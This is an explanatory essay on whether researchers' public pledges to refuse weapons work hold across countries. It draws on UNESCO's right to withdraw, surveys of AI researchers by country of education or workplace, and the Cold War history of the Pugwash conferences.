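# Whether researchers' conscience pledges hold across countries with different political cultures

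## What a conscience pledge is and how to tell whether it holds

A conscience pledge is a public promise by researchers to refuse a specified kind of work on moral grounds. Physicists have made such promises about missile defence, biologists about biological weapons, and AI researchers about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. Some signers only want to avoid taking part themselves, but most want the work to slow down or stop.

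That second aim is hard to achieve within one country. Even if every qualified engineer there refuses to work on a weapon for ten years, engineers in another country who are willing, or who have no choice, will still build it, perhaps somewhat later. The refusers' own government may then decide that it needs one too. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) groups AI-based autonomous weapons with climate change and nuclear weapons as cross-border risks that states cannot deal with adequately unless they cooperate. A pledge is an attempt to get some of that cooperation directly from researchers. Whether it can work depends a good deal on what happens to researchers in Moscow, Beijing or Seoul who also want to refuse.

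### Pledge, petition, moratorium, code

Open letters from scientists commit their signers to very different things, even though they look similar. In a pledge, the signers bind themselves. Signers of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), organised by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk campaign group, promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trade or use of such weapons.

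A petition asks someone else to act. The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The institute lists 134,015 signatures, but signing did not commit anyone to turn down a job. A researcher could sign the statement and continue training larger models without breaking a promise.

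A conscience pledge usually has no end date, whereas a moratorium is an agreed halt that its participants expect to end. In the 1974 moratorium, a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until a conference could weigh the risks, and everyone who agreed expected to resume the work.

A professional code covers the members of a profession whether or not they have signed anything. The American Medical Association's code of ethics, for instance, forbids doctors to take part in executions. How much a code matters depends on who enforces it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, tells governments in a questionnaire that professional codes are legal instruments "if backed by force of law".

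Any of these may rest on a refusal norm, a shared expectation in a profession that its members will decline certain work. A norm can exist without a document, and where it is strong there may be little reason to write one. Real documents also mix the types. The 2018 weapons pledge is partly a petition, since its signers also call on governments to pass laws, and a long list of names does not show whether people cared more about the pledge or the petition. A conditional pledge, which takes effect only if enough others refuse too, including people abroad, is meant to address the problem of borders.

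### Four tests

The number of signatures is the figure that organisers publish, and it is close to useless for judging whether a pledge restrains anything. Four questions do better, in this order:

1. Were the people who signed able to do the work?
2. Did they keep the promise?
3. Did their places stay empty, or did someone or something else do the work?
4. Did the project change?

Many pledges have a problem with who can sign them. The online form for the 2018 weapons pledge collects only a full name, so a poet can sign as easily as a professor of robotics. The poet's signature may have some political value, but it doesn't reduce the number of people available to build the weapon.

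Signers with the right skills can still break their pledge. Signing is easy, and the test comes years later, when a signer gets a job offer, a war starts, or a manager renames the project. Signers can also break a pledge without realizing it. An engineer who improves image recognition for drones may sincerely believe that she has kept a promise about weapons, and if the laboratory is secret, nobody outside can check. A pledge that is never tested is also easy to keep, so the useful evidence is about people who turned down an offer, gave up a grant or left a post.

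Even if every signer keeps the pledge, another person, institution or country, or an AI system, may do the work they refuse. In a hypothetical country, 200 engineers can build a certain guidance system, and the project needs 40 of them. If 120 engineers, a clear majority, sign and keep the pledge, the remaining 80 are enough to fill each post twice. The project is one engineer short only when 161 refuse. This example is crude because not all of the remaining 80 would want the job, and engineers are not interchangeable. If only three people understand the hardest step, refusals by two of them could matter more than the other 118. The example also leaves out foreign engineers, who make refusers easier to replace. Estimating how much a refusal in one country delays the work worldwide requires a separate calculation.

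Even empty posts may make no difference, because large projects often have spare staff, and managers can drop a feature, accept a few months' delay or spend more money. A project's end doesn't prove that the refusers caused it, since weapons programmes also end because they cost too much, tests fail or governments sign a treaty. To pass this last test, a pledge needs evidence that it affected the project, such as a redesign or delay that the managers themselves attribute to missing staff.

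The order of the questions has one exception. Even if other researchers replace those who refuse, a pledge can still change the project if the refusals embarrass a minister or start a debate in parliament. The pledge then works as a petition, and is more credible than most because the signers gave something up. This can happen only where the government has to care about embarrassment.

### Political culture as five features

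The part of political culture that matters for refusal is how far law and custom let researchers refuse, speak, organise, quit and leave the country. It helps to check each of these separately, because labels such as "free" and "authoritarian" are too coarse to predict what happens to a pledge.

| Feature | What to check | Where it matters most for a pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal right to refuse | Statutes, contracts or rulings that protect a researcher who declines a task on grounds of conscience | Keeping the promise |
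| Freedom to speak | Whether researchers who criticise a project in public keep their posts and their liberty | Signing at all |
| Professional bodies independent of the state | Who picks the officers, who pays, whether the body has ever opposed the government | Discouraging colleagues from stepping in as replacements |
| Freedom to quit | Notice periods, service obligations, non-compete clauses, whether anyone hires people who walked out | Keeping the promise |
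| Freedom to leave the country | Travel bans, passport rules, permission requirements | Keeping the promise when everything else has failed |

A state-affiliated professional body is an association of scientists that the state supervises or funds and that follows state policy. It may publish an excellent ethics code, but it is unlikely to back a member who refuses a government project. Exit control is a state's power to stop people from leaving the country or to require permission first.

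The speech row affects how to interpret a list of signatories. If few names come from a country where signing is dangerous, the low number shows very little about what researchers there would refuse in private. The list can't show whether they are willing to build the weapon or are quietly declining by pleading other commitments or doing the work badly.

Freedom to speak is hard to measure for a related reason. Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026) analyses 382 attacks on higher education communities around the world. A count by an outside body is better evidence than a government's account of itself, but a low count for a country can mean either that academics are safe or that they have learned to keep quiet.

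Democracies do not score high on every row. A researcher in most American states can denounce a project in a newspaper without fear of prison, but she may have no right to keep her job if she refuses to work on it, because a private employer can dismiss a worker for almost any reason that no statute forbids. South Korea holds competitive elections but requires men aged 25 or older who have not finished their military service to get permission to travel abroad. These restrictions arose for reasons unrelated to scientists' consciences, such as labour markets and conscription, so a country's general reputation is a poor guide to them.

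Authoritarian governments do not suppress all dissent equally, and officials mostly care about speech that threatens their rule or their military plans. An argument about the ethics of a medical experiment threatens neither, and it may help the country's standing abroad. The Future of Life Institute lists China among 30 countries that have endorsed the call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so a Chinese researcher who calls for a ban in general terms is not obviously contradicting the government. But a researcher who declines an assignment from a military laboratory is refusing the state itself. The table's rows therefore need scoring by subject as well as by country.

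### The right to withdraw in UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018) comes closest to a worldwide right of refusal. Under paragraph 16, researchers may speak openly about the ethical value of a project. They also have "the right to withdraw from those projects if their conscience so dictates" where the work undermines human welfare, dignity and human rights, or is "dual use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Read literally, "dual use" covers a great deal of AI research, since the same image-recognition methods are used in hospitals and in missiles. The right applies whoever the employer is and whatever the research is for.

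Other paragraphs relate to the remaining features of political culture. States should accept that researchers form trade unions and learned societies, and make it easier for them to change employers, leave research, and travel in and out of the country.

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted the text on 13 November 2017 to replace a recommendation from 1974. India Education Diary's *National Reporting on the 2017 UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* reports that some 195 states adopted it. That was effectively the whole membership, including the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany and South Korea. Agreeing was easy, however, because no state had to sign or ratify anything.

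A physicist who withdraws from a missile project at a state laboratory and loses her job can quote paragraph 16 to the director. The director can reply that the Recommendation only advises governments on what they "should" do, and that her government never turned it into law. He may have other arguments, because UNESCO leaves each state to decide who counts as a scientific researcher and what exceptions to allow. Employers may depart from the recommended rights if they specify the cases "as explicitly and narrowly as possible", and nothing in the wording prevents a defence ministry from specifying weapons research. The Recommendation also calls for protection from retribution, but it gives that duty to the institutions that employ, fund and govern researchers, which in her case means the laboratory that dismissed her.

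The Recommendation also gives her no court or tribunal to turn to. Its follow-up consists of reports, which UNESCO's secretariat collects from member states every four years, consolidates and passes to a committee of the Executive Board and then to the General Conference (UNESCO, 2019). The government that owns the laboratory writes the national report. *Critical Voices* (Permanent Delegation of Denmark to UNESCO, October 2021) records that only 35 states, fewer than one in five, reported in the first round. Freedom of conscience was among the indicators they had to address, and none of the 35 reported a new measure to protect scientific freedom. UNESCO has a separate procedure for individual complaints about human rights in its fields, but member states run it, and it cannot order a laboratory to take anyone back.

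The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights offers her somewhat more. States that have ratified this treaty must "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". In 2020 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that supervises the covenant, interpreted that phrase to include a right to withdraw from projects on grounds of conscience. The committee also holds that courts can enforce the wider right to take part in science, and that states should provide remedies when someone violates it. But our physicist would still need a national court willing to apply the committee's interpretation. States may limit the right by law if the limit is proportionate and promotes the general welfare in a democratic society, and a government would surely argue that national defence qualifies. There is also little past practice to draw on. According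 to *The Origin and Contested Meaning of Freedom*, the committee had essentially ignored the clause on research freedom until 2020.

China and Russia are both parties to the covenant, while the United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. On paper, a researcher in Beijing therefore has a firmer right to refuse to work on a weapons project than one in California. This is a good reason to score the legal right to refuse by how courts and employers have treated people who refused.

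## What AI researchers from different countries say they would refuse

Surveys can show roughly how many researchers want to withdraw from work they object to, what that work is, and whether this depends on where they come from, but good surveys are scarce. Only one published survey, conducted in autumn 2019, seems to have both asked AI researchers directly about refusing to work on lethal autonomous weapons and compared opinions by country.

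### The 2019 survey of conference authors

For that survey, Zhang and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (about 17%) responded. Their accepted papers show that they could do AI research, whereas anyone can sign an open online form.

Of those who answered, 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Because that question asks what colleagues should do, it comes close to measuring a shared norm of refusal. Asked about their own conduct, 55% said they would avoid such a project and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Respondents objected much less to other military work, especially software for logistics.

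Even if everyone did what they said, the project could probably still find enough engineers to build the weapon. If 55% avoided it in the hypothetical country with 200 engineers and 40 posts, 90 engineers would remain, more than two for every post. The 31% figure also combines threatening to resign with actually resigning. A researcher who threatens to resign loses little if the manager backs down, while one who resigns loses a salary and perhaps a visa.

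Zhang and colleagues compared respondents by the country where they took their first degree, using a scale from -2 (strong opposition to researchers doing the work) to 2 (strong support).

| First degree from | Autonomous weapons, average | Standard error | Surveillance, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | -1.46 | 0.09 | -0.52 |
| United States | -1.24 | 0.13 | -0.34 |
| China | -0.89 | 0.19 | +0.21 |

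All three groups opposed weapons work on average, and the Chinese-educated group opposed it least. Whether that ranking could be due to chance depends on the standard errors, which measure how much each average would typically vary between samples of the same size. The standard error of the gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

For China and the United States, the standard error of the gap between the averages is √(0.19² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.23. The gap is 0.35, or about 1.5 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. If the two groups held identical views, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in eight.

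For China and Europe, the standard error is √(0.19² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.21, and the gap of 0.57 is 2.7 times as large. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 150 tries. This is decent evidence that Chinese-educated researchers objected less than European-educated ones, but there is no good evidence that they objected less than American-educated ones.

The Chinese and American groups may still differ. The 95% confidence interval for their gap runs from about -0.10 to 0.80, so the Chinese-educated researchers could have been anywhere from 0.10 points more opposed to 0.80 points less opposed. The gap of 0.22 between the American and European groups is also within sampling error, so the table doesn't establish that the two Western groups agree with each other and differ from the Chinese one.

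The Chinese-educated group was probably small. If individual answers typically fell about one point from the group's average, a standard error of 0.19 implies around 28 people. The true number could be somewhat higher if opinions varied more, but a good deal of commentary about Chinese researchers' ethics could still rely on a small sample.

On surveillance, the Chinese-educated group leaned slightly in favour, while the other two leaned against. The Chinese-educated and American groups differed by 0.55. If the uncertainty was about the same as for weapons, that is 2.4 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. A pledge against autonomous weapons would therefore have been more likely to win support from all three groups than a pledge against surveillance work.

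### Origin and workplace

Very few of the 524 respondents worked in China, so comparing respondents by the country of their first degree gives some information about their backgrounds but almost none about the pressures on people who work in China.

If a researcher studied in Beijing, moved to California for her doctorate and answered the questionnaire there, her answer may reflect her upbringing and education, but also her years abroad. Because political culture affects people where they live, her answer can't show what she would have said at a state laboratory in Beijing, where officials may be able to stop her from leaving the country.

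People who emigrate also differ from those who stay. Researchers who disliked their government's uses of technology may have been more eager to leave, in which case the average of -0.89 overstates opposition among those still in China. Emigrants may instead have left mainly for money and cared less than their classmates about the ethics of their work, in which case the average understates it. Separating the effect of where researchers were educated from that of where they work would require asking Chinese-educated researchers in both countries the same questions, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

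The answers also date from 2019, when most respondents knew about autonomous weapons from arguments about them. Since then, armies have used autonomous drones in Ukraine, and American forces reportedly used AI to select targets in Iran in 2026. Some researchers may have become more opposed to the work after seeing it used, and others may have decided that their country needs it.

### What respondents in China said about a pause

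Researchers have run surveys inside China, but on a different subject. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Within a week, two Beijing organisations had asked 566 people about the proposal in an anonymous online questionnaire. According to CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), 27.39% supported the pause, another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models, 30.57% opposed a pause, and 29.51% thought it would not work.

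People in that last group may have shared the letter's worries. Some respondents who rejected a pause or doubted its effect wrote that a real stop was impossible. Their objection, that others would do the work instead, would apply equally to a conscience pledge.

There were very probably 70 people who worked on large models, 32 of whom (45.71%) opposed the pause. CLAI and CAIEG describe the 45.71% inconsistently, in one passage as the share of large-model practitioners who opposed the pause and in another as the share of the pause's opponents who worked on large models. The second description doesn't fit, because there were 173 opponents and no whole number out of 173 comes to 45.71%. A total of 70 practitioners also fits the 81.43% of them, or 57 out of 70, who wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in social services.

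That is well above the rate of about 28% among the other respondents. The people whose work would have stopped liked the idea less. Their support for mandatory rules is encouraging for regulators, but it is little evidence of what they would refuse, because someone can want the government to impose safety rules on every large model and still help train the next one.

A second survey covers students who may become China's leading researchers. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024). About 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In American polls that Corvino and Li cite, between 51% and 61% of adults favoured similar proposals. Those polls took place about a year earlier and covered the general public,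 so part of the difference may come from comparing elite students with all adults.

The students also ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying risk of AI, whereas Chinese-educated researchers in the 2019 survey leaned slightly towards supporting surveillance work. These results may not conflict, since the two groups differ in age and profession, and people can worry about a technology and still think it acceptable for researchers to work on it. Still, the students' ranking is a reason not to treat approval of surveillance as a fixed Chinese attitude.

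### American professionals and Pentagon money

Two older American surveys found much milder opposition than the 58% figure suggests. For one of them, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

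The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions concern different work. Defense Department funding pays for disaster relief, office software and basic research as well as weapons. Aiken and colleagues described hypothetical projects with different purposes, and respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield or back-office ones. Even the battlefield project involved only augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. The same engineer could honestly tell one survey that they would build the headsets and the other that they would refuse to build an autonomous weapon.

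Professionals who had worked for an employer with Defense Department contracts were also more positive than those who hadn't. A survey taken at one time can't show whether experience calms people's fears or people with strong objections avoid such employers.

RAND, an American research institute, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov (2022), the survey reached 1,178 software engineers from defence contractors, Silicon Valley and the alumni of computer science universities. At least a third of respondents from three large software companies felt uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. They would not necessarily refuse to work on them, since many people keep jobs that make them uncomfortable.

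CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* points out that the two surveys agree on some findings but differ in sampling and design. The sponsor may also have affected who responded. RAND's *Data Safeguarding Plan* names two Defense Department offices as the funders. Engineers who want nothing to do with the Pentagon might skip a questionnaire it pays for, though angry ones might answer it to voice their objections.

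### Researcher surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys of AI researchers are bigger, but none of them appears to break down refusal by country. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), the largest, comes from University College London and analyses 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. It covers risks, benefits, responsibility, training data and research funding. Respondents wanted more government money for AI in healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about funding military AI. This gives some idea of their priorities but doesn't show what work they would refuse.

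Two other answers are indirectly relevant to refusal. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world effects, as one would expect refusers to believe. But 51% also thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, is inevitable, and those who thought so were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Researchers who consider a technology inevitable may still refuse to work on it for the sake of their own conscience, but they are unlikely to think that refusing will prevent anything.

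This survey had enough respondents to fill the gap. Of the 3,765 who named the country they worked in, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The group working in China was therefore around 300 people, about ten times the likely size of the Chinese-educated group in 2019, and it was defined by workplace instead of origin. If O'Donovan and colleagues had repeated the 2019 question on weapons, they could probably have distinguished a difference of 0.2 between China and the United States from chance.

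Their published paper doesn't compare China with other countries on any question. They checked whether researchers in Britain differed from the rest on major issues and found no substantial differences. None of the 13 insights in the project's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), is about refusing work.

Other recent work has similar limits. O'Donovan and colleagues review surveys of 2,352 AI scientists on risks and benefits, 475 members of an AI association on the field's direction, and 1,013 experts on AI's effects on society. They mention no question about refusal in any of the three. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The institutions they name are all leading American universities and companies,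 counting London-based Google DeepMind as part of its American parent.

Their interviews do illustrate that worry doesn't always lead to refusal. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the 25 were research scientists at frontier AI companies, so at least two people who held that view were still working at the companies closest to automating AI research when they were interviewed. They may have had good reasons to stay, such as wanting to make the process safer from inside.

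### The public around the researchers

Public opinion also affects how lonely a refusal feels. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, early in 2026. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support of six military uses of AI in every country. A researcher who refuses to build such a system has more public sympathy than one who refuses to analyse satellite images.

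Support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan than elsewhere. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that also found the highest support in China. Fear of the government probably doesn't fully explain the higher support in China and Taiwan, because Taiwan is a democracy. The averages may not be directly comparable, because people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently.

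Nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Jungherr and colleagues calculate that only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. In an older Ipsos poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 60% of Chinese respondents were opposed and 32% were in favour, compared with 52% and 24% of Americans. Both Chinese figures were higher because fewer Chinese respondents had no opinion, so a writer could use the poll to portray China as either more or less hostile to these weapons than the US.

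The public also supports general principles more strongly than it applies them to specific cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, Germans gave an average of 6.17 to the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Yet they rated the fully autonomous defence system at 4.15, slightly on the acceptable side of the midpoint. The word "defence" may partly explain that rating.

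### Who answers, and how honestly

Every survey of researchers described above relied on people who chose to reply. In the 2019 survey, 83% of the 3,030 invited researchers did not. Among those who replied, 58% strongly opposed weapons work. If none of the nonrespondents did, the share among all those invited would be about 10%. If all of them did, it would be about 93%. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires some assumption about the nonrespondents.

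Larger samples don't solve this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but the 4,260 responses they analysed are only about 4% of the invitations. They assume some self-selection. They also offered the questionnaire only in English, to people who publish in English, which probably leaves out many engineers in Chinese or Russian military institutes.

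Aiken and colleagues also had a response rate of 4%. The rate did not noticeably change when they tried an invitation that didn't mention national defence or security, which suggests that the topic wasn't what put people off. They acknowledge that the few who answered may still have had different views from the many who didn't.

Anonymity makes people more willing to admit an unpopular opinion, whether that is enthusiasm for weapons at a liberal university or disgust at them in a defence firm. But it also means nobody can check five years later whether the people who said they would resign did so. A public pledge makes it possible to follow the signers, but some of them may have signed because their colleagues were watching.

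Respondents who are promised anonymity may not feel anonymous. The students Corvino and Li surveyed had to give an ID from WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, to receive at most 20 yuan ($2.80). Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the security apparatus may have led some students to give acceptable answers instead of true ones. A frightened researcher can also delete the invitation, which leaves her opinion out of the results.

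Respondents who are afraid shift their answers towards what they think the authorities want, so the direction of the error depends on the question. In China it is fairly safe to oppose autonomous weapons in general terms, but riskier to oppose police surveillance. In the student survey, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, as one would expect from both sincere and nervous respondents. But the same students ranked surveillance as their top worry, so fear can't explain all their answers.

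### Why fewer people refuse than say they will

Resigning may mean losing an income, colleagues and a half-finished project, and people are not very good at predicting how much those losses will matter to them when they have to decide. Respondents also tend to describe the person they would like to be, which raises the share who say they would resign among academics who admire conscientious objectors.

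Refusing is also riskier for some researchers than for others. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, urge AI researchers to refuse military collaborations where they can, but note that early-career researchers often have little freedom and that international students may face additional risks if they protest. A tenured professor and a doctoral student on a visa can make the same pledge but have very different chances of keeping it. Junior researchers do much of the practical work on most projects, so a manager would notice their refusals first.

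Survey questions also describe the work more clearly than employers do. When a manager asks an engineer for better object tracking in bad weather, she has a financial reason not to recognise that the work is for a weapon she once said she would avoid.

Researchers' refusals may also depend on what other countries do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll from spring 2025 in which 39% of American adults supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53% when the question specified that another country was building them. Researchers may be less likely than the general public to change their minds. But if some reason the same way, their refusal has an unstated condition that no rival country is building such weapons, and it would lapse when a rival's programme made it matter.

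The best-known real case fits this pattern. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, and several resigned. The letter was only a petition, so the ratio of resignations to signatures doesn't show how often people act on a pledge. No survey of AI researchers seems to have tracked what its respondents did later, so there is no sound way to say whether the 31% from 2019 should be lowered to 20%, 5% or less than 1%.

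Surveys can also underestimate refusal where refusing is dangerous, because people who quietly decline may not admit it. The same questionnaire could therefore overstate refusal in California and understate it in Beijing.

A method called the list experiment deals with part of this. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed papers for a conference", and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half do the same with a fifth statement added, "I have turned down military work." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, then about 30% have turned down military work. Because the fifth statement is about the past, respondents also don't have to predict what they would do. But the method is less precise. With 300 respondents in China, the margin of error would be roughly 23 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct question,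 which some of them would be afraid to answer.

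## Pugwash and the physicists of the Cold War

Nuclear physicists left a forty-year record of what they did under very different governments, whereas surveys show what researchers expect to do. Few of these physicists refused weapons work. The best-known body they founded, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, tried to restrain governments by advising them. The few who broke with weapons programmes mostly did so alone, and the consequences they faced depended heavily on where they lived.

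### From the manifesto to the first conference

On 9 July 1955, in London, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which had eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein. The manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet to discuss the danger. It was a petition in form, since it did not ask anyone to stop building bombs.

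Only one signatory, Leopold Infeld of Poland, lived in the Eastern bloc. Russell had also sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. According to Fabian Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), Skobel'tsyn sent a cautiously positive reply, which the Communist Party leadership had approved, but he wanted to meet and edit the text first. The meeting never took place, and no Soviet scientist signed. Russell had also approached the geologist Li Siguang, and officials in Beijing spent months drafting replies in Li's name but never sent one.

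Russell and his colleagues planned to hold the conference in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 disrupted the plan. Cyrus Eaton, a rich Canadian-American industrialist, then paid for a meeting in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The Pugwash Conference's *Statement* (1957) lists 20 signatories from ten countries: six from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two from Britain, and one each from Australia, Austria, Canada, China, France and Poland. Several of them, including Joseph Rotblat and Victor Weisskopf, had worked on the American atomic bomb.

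### How Moscow chose its delegates

The Soviet delegation had a fourth member, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who came as a translator and also monitored the meeting for the KGB. The Presidium of the party's Central Committee had approved all four. Their leader, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, had belonged to the party since 1932 and was a central figure in the Academy of Sciences' foreign relations.

Before the second conference, in Canada in spring 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives, which even covered their opening statement. Their instructions for the third, in Austria that September, were to advertise Soviet science and to get the other participants to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East.

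On the party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists had also signed a call for a ban on nuclear weapons by 13 August 1957. Many may have meant it, but the call supported their government's latest proposal, so they could sign safely and might have put themselves at risk by refusing.

Western participants didn't need a party committee's approval, though their governments could make participation difficult. In 1958 American officials delayed the French scientist Michel Magat's visa until it was too late for him to travel to Vermont, where he was due to speak. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report that portrayed the American participants as dupes of the Soviet Union, and potential donors avoided Pugwash.

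Circumstances also varied within each bloc. Austrian Pugwash scientists largely agreed with their government about communism and nuclear energy, while East Germans had trouble attending conferences in NATO countries. Kraft (2018) introduces studies of several national groups and relates their work to each country's experience of the Second World War and its position on nuclear weapons.

### Advice instead of refusal

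Pugwash invited senior scientists to meet for three to five days, on the understanding that nobody would attribute their remarks outside the room. Afterwards they passed ideas on to officials they knew. Pugwash never required participants to refuse any work, either to be admitted or as a result of attending, even though some scientists had already made such a pledge. Eighteen West German physicists had publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons three months before the first conference, and one of them, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, attended the second.

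That condition would have excluded the people who made the conferences worth a government's attention. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, backed Topchiev's plan for talks with the Americans in 1958. The Soviet delegation to the 1960 conference in Moscow included Kurchatov's successor, Anatolii Aleksandrov, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Western participants came to include John Cockcroft, who helped lead Britain's nuclear programme, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the American government. A physicist who had resigned on principle would have known much less about what his government might accept.

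The arrangement suited an authoritarian state surprisingly well. American scientists could criticise their government but often struggled to get a hearing from it. In 1960 George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, told the chair of the American group that he was not at all sure the conferences had any value. Topchiev couldn't criticise his government in public, but he could get a letter to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* concludes from this difference that the West influenced the East through Pugwash more than the East influenced the West. The Soviet Union had no independent peace movement, but scientists in favour with the leadership could affect policy, and they listened closely to their Western colleagues.

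### A channel to the test-ban treaty

The talks on banning nuclear tests illustrate how an idea moved from a conference to a government. At the 1958 meeting in Canada, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists discuss disarmament unofficially. Topchiev took the suggestion home. In June he, Kurchatov and the minister in charge of the nuclear programme proposed to Khrushchev that the Academy host such a meeting, and the party leadership agreed on the 17th.

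The meeting didn't happen that year. In September 1959 Szilard wrote to Khrushchev through Topchiev and enclosed a paper accepting mutual deterrence, a position that clashed with the Soviet line of complete disarmament. Topchiev forwarded it to the Central Committee with a summary of the most disturbing parts, and advised against publishing it because the Soviet press would have to attack it. This kept Szilard as a contact without printing his opinions in a Soviet newspaper.

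American and Soviet scientists finally held their separate talks in Moscow in late 1960, right after the sixth Pugwash conference. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the conference and reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with the incoming president, John F. Kennedy, on a test ban. Kennedy then appointed Wiesner as his science adviser. In a 1987 letter, Wiesner recalled that his Pugwash contacts had been very important to his work on the ban.

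The main obstacle to a comprehensive test ban was inspection. Washington wanted to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a small underground explosion, but Moscow regarded foreign inspectors as potential spies. At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspectors. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year.

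So a proposal from a Pugwash meeting had become part of the Soviet government's position within about three months. It didn't settle the matter, because the Americans wanted eight to ten inspections. In August 1963 the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that left out underground tests, so it needed no black boxes.

### Did Pugwash make a difference?

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that networks of scientists and doctors across the Iron Curtain made an important contribution to arms control, whereas many observers consider their influence negligible. Physics Today's review calls the book's argument powerful and describes how closely it follows Khrushchev's changing approach to the test ban. There is decent evidence that the networks had some influence. Soviet archives show that Szilard's proposal reached the party leadership, and Wiesner brought what he had heard in Moscow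 to the White House.

It is much harder to show that the treaty depended on any of this. The Soviet government had proposed a halt to testing in June 1957, a month before the first conference, so the scientists were often arguing for something it already supported. American experts had recommended unmanned seismic stations in 1959, so the London participants were mostly reviving an earlier idea. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and other go-betweens, such as the American editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between them.

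Pugwash failed to stop some of the decisions its members most opposed. Khrushchev resumed testing ten days after the 1958 conference in Austria ended, and did so again in 1961. During the Senate hearings on the treaty, conservative senators claimed that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow while their country was planning tests. The scientists may not have known about the plans. If so, they weren't lying, but they were a poor source on their government's intentions. The fifth conference, in 1959, was about biological and chemical weapons, but the Soviet Union later built a huge secret biological weapons programme.

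The witnesses also had reasons to exaggerate. Topchiev needed to persuade the party that the conferences were worth attending, so his reports stressed how well his delegation had defended Soviet policy. In 1960 the official statement on the Moscow conference called the atmosphere cordial, while the Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the start. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. In a later forum published by ISSF, he acknowledged that newer research covered the Soviet side much more fully than his book had. Kraft and Sachse, who have seen much of that research, still consider influence so hard to trace that they prefer to study what Pugwash meant to the people involved.

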